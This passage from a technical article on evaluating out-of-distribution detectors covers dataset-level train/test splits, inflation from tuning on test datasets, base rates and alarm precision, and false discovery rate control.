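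The images in SSB-hard, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD all come from ImageNet-21K. A detector that does well on one of these datasets is likely to do well on the others for the same reasons, so the three provide less evidence than three datasets from unrelated sources.

Fi-ImageNet-1k had a higher FPR95 than all 14 earlier datasets for each of the eight classifiers. If the 15 datasets were exchangeable, the newest would have a one-in-fifteen chance of being the hardest for any given classifier. But there was no reason to assume exchangeability, because Rozumnyi and colleagues deliberately built Fi-ImageNet-1k from pictures that people had mistaken for known classes.

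An evaluator can sometimes make the assumption true by randomising. A hospital group with 60 scanner sites could draw 19 at random for testing. For new classes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* suggests leaving some classes of a dataset out of training. If the evaluator chooses 20 of CIFAR-100's classes at random, trains on the other 80 and tests on 19 of the 20, the remaining class has a 5% chance of giving the lowest rejection rate of the 20. The guarantee then covers only new classes from the same collection, not random noise, which Kirchheim and colleagues found harder to detect than held-out classes.

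In some applications, the user already has a few inputs from the new source. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) develops predictions for this intermediate case, where the new group is partly observed. For a detector, it is simpler to run it on those inputs and measure the rejection rate. If the inputs are a random sample of the new source, 100 of them give an estimate of its rejection rate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

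### Rankings that change with the dataset

Several experiments have measured how badly results on one dataset predict results on another. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) used one dataset as the ID data, a second for OOD inputs to fit the rejection rule, and a third for OOD inputs used only in the test. They ran all 308 compatible combinations and compared the results with those from the 46 pairs in the usual design, which uses the second dataset for both fitting and testing.

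One method was an ordinary neural network trained to tell the first two datasets apart. It was almost perfect on new images from those two, but its average accuracy on the third dataset was 68%, where guessing would give 50%. The methods with the most freedom to adapt to the second dataset tended to lose the most accuracy. The best method overall was ODIN, which slightly alters each image and then thresholds the classifier's rescaled largest probability. Its average accuracy was below 80%.

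The 308 combinations come from only seven image datasets and two kinds of noise, so they are far from independent, and the paper's error bars are too narrow for predicting results on a new source. The low accuracies may also make the scores look worse than they were. Shafaei and colleagues set each threshold to separate the ID data from the second dataset, and a badly placed threshold lowers accuracy even if the score ranks inputs well. Setting the threshold from ID data alone avoids that loss. Neither problem is enough to account for the fall from near-perfect accuracy to 68%.

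Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, asked whether the ranking of detectors is stable. They compared the largest-probability score, ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance and their own distance-based method on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, without tuning on OOD data. No method beat any other on all 16 pairs. The Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12 pairs, but on only 3 when they trained the classifiers on a tenth of the data.

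Winning 12 of 16 pairs is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pairs reuse the same few datasets. Even if the pairs were independent, a particular detector would win at least 12 about 4% of the time against an equally good one. By the same calculation, five test sets can't settle a close contest, because one or the other of two equally good detectors would win all five with probability 1/16.

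Tajwar and colleagues also constructed two small examples to show that the reversals aren't just noise. In the first, the foreign points lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the two known classes. The classifier gives one class a very high probability at these points, so the largest-probability score has an AUROC of 0, while a distance-based score reaches 1. In the second, the foreign points lie near the boundary, and so do a few unusual ID points. The largest-probability score has an AUROC of 1 and the distance-based score 0.325. Both scores classify the ID data perfectly in both examples.

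Even with larger classifiers, the best detector still depends on the dataset. When Rozumnyi and colleagues used EVA02-L, seven detectors each had the lowest FPR95 on at least one of the 11 older full datasets. Reporting the best of 21 detectors on each dataset shows how hard the datasets are, but a user has to pick one detector before knowing where the out-of-distribution inputs will come from.

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven zero-shot detectors, which compare an image with the names of the known classes and need no training on those classes. Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one of the 17 ID datasets, and the ranking changed repeatedly across datasets. NegLabel, the outside-label score described above with dictionary words as its labels, beat the simpler MCM score by 13.1 points on ImageNet but lost to it by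 38.4 points on MNIST. In a further comparison, changing only the underlying vision-language model changed which detector was best in 7 of 13 settings.

This study mainly varied the ID data, so it provides less evidence about how one deployed detector would treat a series of foreign sources. Its findings are a strong reason not to choose a detector for satellite pictures or handwriting based on the detector's ImageNet results. De la Jara and colleagues recommend reporting the worst domain and testing again whenever the ID data or the model changes.

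They also propose rejecting an image if any of three measures looks unusual for ID data. On five benchmark tasks, this narrowed the gap between the best and worst of five detectors from about 30 points of FPR95 to about 3. But they had developed the method on smaller samples of the same five tasks, so those figures don't show how well it would work on new ones.

### Detectors that learn to recognise a dataset

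Tuning on a test set makes results even less transferable. Many detectors have settings to choose, and some learn weights from example OOD images. Developers usually guard against overfitting by splitting an OOD dataset in two, fitting on one half and testing on the other. This can show whether the detector has memorised particular images, but not whether it has learned to recognise the dataset, because both halves come from the same one.

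Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured the difference. They split the ID evaluation images into halves A and B, and each OOD dataset into a fitting half and a test half. For each OOD dataset t, they then compared two protocols:

- **Within:** fit on A and the fitting half of t, then test on B and the test half of t.
- **Hold-out:** fit on A and the fitting halves of all the other OOD datasets, then test on the same images as before.

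The inflation is the AUROC under the first protocol minus the AUROC under the second, averaged over the OOD datasets. Both protocols use the same test images and the same ID fitting images, so this difference measures only the benefit of having seen the target dataset.

The ImageNet experiments used 11 public classifiers and five OOD datasets, and the CIFAR-100 experiments used six network designs and six OOD datasets. The baseline, VarRatio, is a score with no settings to tune. It takes an image's distances to the average of each known class and subtracts the logarithm of their variance from the logarithm of the smallest distance. The table compares VarRatio with fits of increasing flexibility. The "13 measures" include distances to classes and functions of the classifier's logits.

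| What the developer fits | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, hold-out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0.8913 | 0.8913 | 0.8084 | 0.8084 |
| One constant | 0.8991 | 0.8939 | 0.8228 | 0.8075 |
| Linear combination of 13 measures | 0.9209 | 0.9015 | 0.8523 | 0.8042 |
| Neural network on 13 measures | 0.9337 | 0.8984 | 0.8762 | 0.7977 |
| Linear combination of all features | 0.9891 | 0.9165 | 0.9451 | 0.7470 |

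Under the usual protocol, the linear fit on all features appears to beat VarRatio by 9.8 points on ImageNet, but the gain is only 2.5 points on an unseen dataset. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.7 points becomes a loss of 6.1. None of the fits beat VarRatio on unseen datasets for CIFAR-100, so a developer who trusted the usual protocol would have replaced VarRatio with a worse detector.

The difference is larger still at a fixed threshold. When the detector accepts 95% of ID images, the linear fit on ImageNet features detects 95% of OOD images under the within protocol and 65% under hold-out. On CIFAR-100, it detects 74% under the within protocol and 20% under hold-out, while VarRatio, which uses no OOD data, detects 27%.

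#### Class identity matters more than the number of parameters

Ordinary overfitting gets worse as a model gains parameters. Lee and Kang tested whether it explains the inflation by fitting larger and larger networks to the same 13 measures on ImageNet. Going from 13 parameters to 540,000 raised the inflation only from 1.9 to 3.6 points, and the AUROC on unseen datasets stayed close to 0.90.

The inputs to the fit had a much larger effect. In the clearest experiment, a linear fit used each image's distances to all the class averages and the length of its feature vector. One version listed the distances in a fixed order of classes. The other sorted them by size, which keeps the same numbers but removes the information about which class each belongs to. Sorting reduced the inflation from 8.3 to 3.1 points on ImageNet and from 16.8 to 6.8 on CIFAR-100. It reduced the inflation for all 17 classifiers.

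Suppose many images in a texture dataset lie closest to the class "honeycomb". A detector fitted to half of that dataset, using distances labelled by class, can learn to treat closeness to "honeycomb" as a sign that an image is out of distribution. It will do well on the other half but be no better at detecting images of fur seals. Sorting the distances removes the class labels, so the detector has to rely on something more general, such as the image being unusually far from every class.

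#### A length and an angle

Lee and Kang derived a formula for the gap for linear fits. The formula expresses how well a score separates two groups as d′, the distance between the groups' average scores in standard deviations. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

Let Δ be the vector from the mean features of ID inputs to the mean features of the target dataset, with distances scaled by how much ID features vary. A linear score ranks inputs by how far they lie along one direction.

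1. If the developer fits on the target dataset, the best direction is along Δ, and the separation is its full length, ‖Δ‖.
2. If the developer fits on other datasets, the direction is along their average displacement. Only the part of Δ in that direction helps, so the separation is ‖Δ‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two displacements.
3. Subtracting one from the other gives

> inflation in d′ = ‖Δ‖ × (1 − cos θ)

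If a target dataset is at a distance of 2 and its displacement is at 60° to the average displacement of the others, the cosine is 0.5. Fitting on the target gives d′ = 2 and an AUROC of 0.921, while fitting on the others gives d′ = 1 and an AUROC of 0.760. Fitting on the target therefore inflates d′ by 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 and AUROC by 16 points. With a cosine of 0.9, fitting on the others would give d′ = 1.8 and an AUROC of 0.898, so AUROC would be inflated by only about 2 points.

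The paper's measurements show that inflation depends on both length and cosine. On ImageNet, the 13 measures had an average length of 1.61 and an average cosine of 0.891, which predicts an inflation of 0.18; the measured value was 0.17. Thirteen random directions in feature space had a length of only 0.55, but their lower cosine of 0.403 led to a larger predicted inflation of 0.33, and the measured value was 0.41. Across 274 combinations of classifier and input, predicted and measured inflation had a rank correlation of 0.973.

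The formula assumes that ID and OOD inputs have the same covariance, and it applies to neural-network fits only by analogy. With it, the developer doesn't have to refit the detector for every held-out dataset, but still has to collect several datasets because one isn't enough to calculate the angle.

Fitting on more datasets reduces the inflation, but slowly. With the class distances in fixed order, going from one fitting dataset to five on CIFAR-100 lowered it from 25.9 to 16.8 points. On ImageNet, going from one to four lowered it from 13.7 to 8.3. In both cases it was still falling when there were no more datasets to add.

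Removing information about dataset identity is difficult. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) studied classifiers that flag malicious prompts to language models and also tested them on whole datasets left out of training. A linear model identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy from features of a language model's internal activations. Deleting the 16 directions that best predicted the dataset lowered average performance on left-out datasets by 1.75 points. Performance rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another, so the deletion had also removed information that the classifier needed.

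#### One constant is safe to tune

OpenOOD designates a validation dataset for choosing settings. When Lee and Kang tuned a single constant on that dataset and kept it for all the others, the tuning did no harm. The inflation was −0.02 points on ImageNet and +0.01 on CIFAR-100. The constant sets the balance between the smallest class distance and the variance of the distances, so it can encode little about what a particular dataset looks like.

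Tuning the same constant separately on each test dataset did inflate the result, by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. The datasets designated for tuning, OpenImage-O and Tiny ImageNet, are also among the reported test sets, so one result in each benchmark wasn't properly held out. That overlap would tend to increase the inflation, which makes the near-zero figures more convincing. But they come from one type of detector on two benchmarks, so a developer with three or four settings to choose should measure the inflation rather than assume it is zero.

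### Splitting by dataset

The remedy is to treat the dataset as the unit when dividing data between development and testing, just as an evaluator with video data assigns whole clips. The procedure is:

1. **Group the sources.** Put datasets with a common origin in the same group, so that SSB-hard can't be used for tuning while ImageNet-OOD serves as a supposedly new source.
2. **Assign whole groups at random** to a tuning set or a final set before running any detector. The final set should get most of them, because its size determines how much the worst result means.
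3. **Make every choice on the tuning set.** This covers the type of score, the network layer, the image preprocessing and any constants. The threshold still comes from ID calibration data alone.
4. **Give each tuning dataset equal weight.** If the developer simply pools the images, the largest dataset dominates. SSB-hard alone supplies 55.6% of the OOD images in Lee and Kang's ImageNet experiments.
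5. **Measure the inflation within the tuning set** by leaving out one group at a time. If a flexible fit gains little on the groups it hasn't seen, use the simpler score.
6. **Freeze the detector and its threshold,** and record the version.
7. **Run the final set once.** Report the rejection rate and number of images for each dataset separately, and name the worst one. An average can accompany these figures but shouldn't replace them.

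If the developer changes the detector after seeing its results on the final test datasets, those datasets have become tuning data, and the revised detector needs new ones. This applies even to a small change made because of one bad result, since the developer would probably have left the detector alone if that result had been good.

With only five or six groups, setting most aside leaves too few for tuning. The evaluator can instead hold out each group in turn, as Lee and Kang did, and report every result. Each result then comes from a slightly different fit, and the deployed detector, fitted on all the groups, has no held-out result. The rotation also protects only the choices that the developer repeats from scratch each time. If the developer picked the type of score after looking at all six datasets, none of the six results is fully independent of that choice.

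Public benchmarks cause a similar problem because their test sets have already influenced which detectors became popular. A developer who adopts a well-known score without tuning anything still benefits from years of selection on datasets such as SVHN and Textures. The final set should therefore include at least one source that has never appeared in a public benchmark, preferably collected where the detector will be used.

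## What the rates mean once the detector is in use

The person who handles a detector's alarms wants to know how likely each rejected input is to be foreign. That probability depends on how common foreign inputs are, which a table of rejection rates doesn't show.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose a detector with a false rejection rate of 5% receives 10,000 inputs, 100 of them foreign. It wrongly rejects 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs.

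If the detector catches 98% of the foreign inputs, it also raises 98 true alarms, so about one in six of its 593 alarms is correct. If it catches 36%, close to the best result for an ordinary classifier on Fi-ImageNet-1k, only 36 of its 531 alarms are correct, or about one in fifteen. The other 64 foreign inputs go undetected.

With π for the share of foreign inputs, d for the detection rate and f for the false rejection rate, the general formula is

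> share of alarms that are right = π × d / (π × d + (1 − π) × f)

When 1% of inputs are foreign (π = 1%), there are 99 in-distribution (ID) inputs for every foreign one. Half the alarms are then right only if the detector's rejection rate on foreign inputs, d, is 99 times its rejection rate on ID inputs, f. If f is 5%, d can be at most 20 times f, because d can't exceed 100%. Even a detector that rejected every foreign input would be right in only 17% of its alarms.

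Test sets usually contain a far larger share of foreign inputs than a deployed system would see. The experiment in Table A used 26,032 SVHN images, which show house numbers, and 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. Across those two sets, 98% of rejections were correct. If house numbers made up only 1% of the inputs and the rejection rates stayed the same, only 19% of rejections would be correct.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) treats this mistake as a case of the base-rate fallacy, the habit of ignoring how common something is when judging evidence for it. Three common summary figures also depend on the mix of inputs: the area under the precision-recall curve (precision is the share of alarms that are right), the F1-score and accuracy. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports all three. It also reports two that don't depend on the mix, the detection rate at a 5% false rejection rate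 and AUROC. In the example above, a detector that rejects nothing has an accuracy of 99%, while the one that catches 98 of the 100 foreign inputs has 95%.

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives a real example from the detection of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are synthetic, 57% of one detector's alarms are correct, compared with 13% of an ensemble's. The ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times the single detector's, and by the formula above it catches only about 6% more synthetic images.

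### What a lower nominal rate costs

Reducing α to 1% cuts the false alarms from 495 to 99. About half of the first detector's alarms would then be right if it still caught 98 foreign inputs, but the higher threshold makes it miss more of them. The estimates of this loss in the table assume that ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. For the weaker detector, this assumption implies an AUROC of 0.82, close to the 0.81 that Rozumnyi and colleagues measured for the combination with the lowest FPR95 among ordinary classifiers.

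| Detector | α | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms right | Foreign inputs accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger | 5% | 98 | 495 | 17% | 2 |
| Stronger | 1% | 92 | 99 | 48% | 8 |
| Stronger | 0.1% | 73 | 10 | 88% | 27 |
| Weaker | 5% | 36 | 495 | 7% | 64 |
| Weaker | 1% | 15 | 99 | 13% | 85 |
| Weaker | 0.1% | 4 | 10 | 26% | 96 |

Raising the stronger detector's false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% adds 396 false alarms and catches about 6.5 more foreign inputs, or roughly 60 false alarms per additional catch. This is worthwhile only if missing a foreign input does more than about 60 times the harm of a false alarm.

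These counts also depend on which inputs happen to be in the calibration set. At α = 5%, the range of 3.7% to 6.5% given earlier for 1,000 calibration inputs means about 370 to 640 false alarms. Between 13% and 21% of the stronger detector's alarms are then correct.

The user can estimate this share by checking a random sample of about 100 alarms. Misses are harder to count. Of the 9,469 inputs the weaker detector accepts, 64 are foreign, so a random sample of 500 accepted inputs would contain only three or four.

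### Why a higher AUROC can mean fewer detections

AUROC equals the average detection rate over all false rejection rates from 0% to 100%. A user who can tolerate a false rejection rate of at most 5% has no use for most of that range.

Because AUROC is an average over thresholds, a detector with a higher AUROC can catch fewer OOD inputs at the threshold in use. As an extreme example, suppose one detector scores every OOD input just below the top 5% of ID inputs. Each OOD input outranks 95% of ID inputs, so the AUROC is 0.95, but a threshold that rejects 5% of ID inputs catches no OOD inputs. Suppose a second detector scores 60% of OOD inputs above every ID input, and the scores of the other 40% are distributed like those of ID inputs. Its AUROC is only 0.80, but it catches 62% of OOD inputs when it also rejects 5% of ID inputs.

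Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated three less extreme detectors, all with an AUROC of 0.847. At a 5% false rejection rate, the detectors missed 46%, 54% and 80% of OOD inputs. The ranking reversed when the threshold was set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. The detector that had missed 80% then rejected the fewest ID inputs, 46% compared with 61% and 63% for the others.

Real detectors can also rank differently by AUROC than by detection rate at a fixed false rejection rate. For the EVA02-L classifier on Fi-ImageNet-1k, Rozumnyi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.801 for KL-Matching, which compares an image's class probabilities with typical ones, and 0.689 for the energy score. But at a 5% false rejection rate, KL-Matching detects 25% of the foreign images and the energy score detects 33%.

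A detector with a respectable AUROC can still have a low detection rate. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, trained on CIFAR-10, and measured an AUROC of 0.90 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. With the threshold set at a 5% false rejection rate, ODIN caught only 49% of the house numbers. A second threshold, chosen to balance the two kinds of error on CIFAR-100, caught 83% but rejected 20% of clean images. If 1% of inputs were house numbers, switching to the second threshold would reduce the share of alarms that were correct from 9% to 4%.

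Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose summarising a detector by the area under the threshold curve, which averages both error rates over all thresholds between 0 and 1. Detectors do better on this measure when they leave a wide gap between ID and OOD scores. I don't think this solves the problem, because stretching the scores changes the area without changing how the detector ranks any two inputs. If the threshold is set at a rank in the calibration set, the detector makes exactly the same decisions before and after the stretching. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and recommend also reporting error rates at one fixed threshold.

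#### When the time of the alarm matters

A detector that monitors a running system also has to raise the alarm in time. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft landing, controlled by a policy trained through trial and error. It introduced nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors and a stuck engine, a third of the way through each run. This left the detector 334 steps to raise an alarm, and the benchmark recorded a run without an alarm as a delay of 334 steps.

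These are the averages for five of the detectors. The third column gives the share of clean steps rejected at the threshold that rejects 95% of faulty steps.

| Detector | AUROC | Clean steps rejected | Delay in steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error of a dynamics model | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
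| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

The detector with the best AUROC was the slowest of the eight. Much of the delay came from its threshold, which Mittag and colleagues set at the highest score in held-out clean data. Most of the other detectors used a high percentile instead. The differences in delay therefore reflect the thresholds as well as the scores.

A short delay isn't necessarily a success either. The cumulative sum ranked faulty steps no better than chance, but it raised the alarm sooner than the dynamics model. A detector that rejected 1% of steps at random would raise its first alarm after about 100 steps on average. Reports of delays therefore need to include the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

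### Controlling the share of false alarms

A fixed α limits the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects. Some users would rather limit the share of alarms that are wrong, which was 83% for the stronger detector at α = 5%. The false discovery rate is the expected value of that share, which is counted as zero for a batch with no alarms.

The standard way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It works on a batch of m inputs and uses their conformal p-values, the ranks among calibration scores described earlier:

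1. Choose a target q for the false discovery rate, such as 10%.
2. Compute the p-value of every input in the batch.
3. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
4. Compare the k-th smallest with the limit q × k / m.
5. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its limit, and reject the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

Here is a batch of ten inputs with q = 10% and 999 calibration inputs. The five p-values not shown are all above 0.12.

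| k | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | no |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 0.120 | 0.05 | no |

The largest k whose p-value is within its limit is 4, so the procedure rejects four inputs, including the third, whose p-value is above its own limit. The decision on one input depends on the rest of the batch. If the input with p = 0.038 had the smallest p-value in its batch and no other input was within its limit, the procedure would accept it.

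The limits come from counting wrong rejections. Rejecting every input with a p-value up to t wrongly rejects at most m × t ID inputs on average. At t = q × k / m, this bound is q × k, which is a share q of the k rejections.

This count isn't a proof, because k depends on the same data. The p-values also depend on each other, because they share a calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every input in the batch gets a lower p-value. Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence is positive, which is harmless here. If scores have no ties and the ID inputs are independent, the false discovery rate is at most q times the share of ID inputs in the batch.

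Other methods are unreliable when the p-values are dependent in this way. One is Fisher's combination test, which pools the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any foreign input. Bates and colleagues show that with a large calibration set and a batch three times its size, this test, run at a nominal 5% level, raises a false alarm about 20% of the time.

#### Control doesn't guarantee detection

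A detector that never rejects anything has a false discovery rate of zero. In the example with 100 foreign inputs among 10,000, and under the same normal assumption, the procedure at q = 10% would catch about 70 foreign inputs with the stronger detector and raise about 8 false alarms. With the weaker detector it would catch practically none, because no threshold that catches a useful number of foreign inputs would keep nine in ten alarms correct.

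Those figures also depend on a large calibration set. With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the procedure rejects either at least m / (q × (n + 1)) inputs or none. With 1,000 calibration inputs, at least 100 of the 10,000 would have to score above every calibration input. With the stronger detector, typically only about 80 would, so the procedure would usually reject nothing. With 10,000 calibration inputs, the minimum falls to 10.

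*Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) calculates how severe this limit can be. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a batch of 1,000 and q = 10%, the procedure must reject at least ten inputs or none. Even a score that separates foreign inputs perfectly then detects only 3.1% of them on average when the batch contains five, but detects all of them when it contains ten. The paper's simulations also show that scores with equal AUROC can differ in detection rate by tens of percentage points under this procedure, because only the very smallest p-values count.

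The guarantee also fails if ID inputs have changed since calibration. When the change is known, weighting the calibration inputs can make each p-value valid again. But *Almost Controlled* (2026) proves that, with weighted p-values, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure doesn't always control the false discovery rate in finite samples.

#### Bounding the share in one batch

The false discovery rate is an average over batches and calibration sets. A rate of 10% could mean that one alarm in ten is wrong in every batch, or that all the alarms are wrong in a tenth of batches and none in the others. The guarantee holds only if the user chooses the target rate q before seeing the results. Someone who starts at 5%, sees too few alarms and moves to 10% loses the guarantee.

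Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, address both problems with a bound on the realised share of false alarms. The joint distribution of ID p-values is known exactly, whatever the detector, so they can simulate it with random numbers. From many simulated batches, they find a curve G(t) such that, with 90% probability, the share of p-values up to t stays below G(t) for every t at once. This gives

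> share of false alarms at cutoff t ≤ m × G(t) / number of alarms at t

Because the bound holds for all cutoffs together, the user may look at the results before choosing one. In a simulation with 1,000 calibration inputs and 1,000 test inputs, a refined version of the bound held at every cutoff in 96 of 100 runs. In an experiment on drug candidates, Song and colleagues imitated an analyst who raised q until the procedure selected at least 5% of the candidates. The final q was lower than the actual share of false selections, while their bound stayed above that share. Covering all cutoffs makes the bound looser at any single one, so a user who can commit to one cutoff in advance would do better to look for a tighter bound.

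### What an adequate report contains

A reader needs six things to judge a detector from its rejection rates. The last column gives them for SDIM-logit with the ResNeXt classifier.

| Item | What to state | SDIM-logit in Table A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Which inputs the detector should reject, and whether a blurred image of a known class is one of them | Unknown classes and corrupted images |
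| Source of the threshold | The data, their number, and whether they played any part in training | Correctly classified training images, with one threshold per class |
| Clean rejection rate | The nominal rate, the range expected by chance, and the observed rate with an interval | Nominal 1%, expected 0.8% to 1.2%, observed 4.19% (3.8% to 4.6%) |
| Corrupted inputs | The shares of errors caught and correct answers lost, for each corruption and severity | 88% and 22% at severity 1; 89% and 49% at severity 5; no breakdown by corruption |
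| OOD datasets | The rejection rate and number of inputs for each one, and whether it influenced any design choice | 98.54% of 26,032 SVHN images; no other dataset |
| Share of foreign inputs | The assumed share in use, and the share of alarms that would then be right | No assumption stated |

If the share of foreign inputs is unknown, the evaluator can give results for several possible shares. With SDIM-logit's rates and house numbers as the only foreign inputs, 2% of alarms would be correct if 0.1% of all inputs were foreign, 19% if 1% were, and 72% if 10% were. A user with a rough idea of the share can then judge whether the alarms would be worth checking.

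Mittag and colleagues also ask for random seeds, software versions and the method used to calculate each confidence interval, so that others can repeat the test. For a detector that monitors a sequence, the report should also give the average detection delay and the number of false alarms per hour at the threshold in use.
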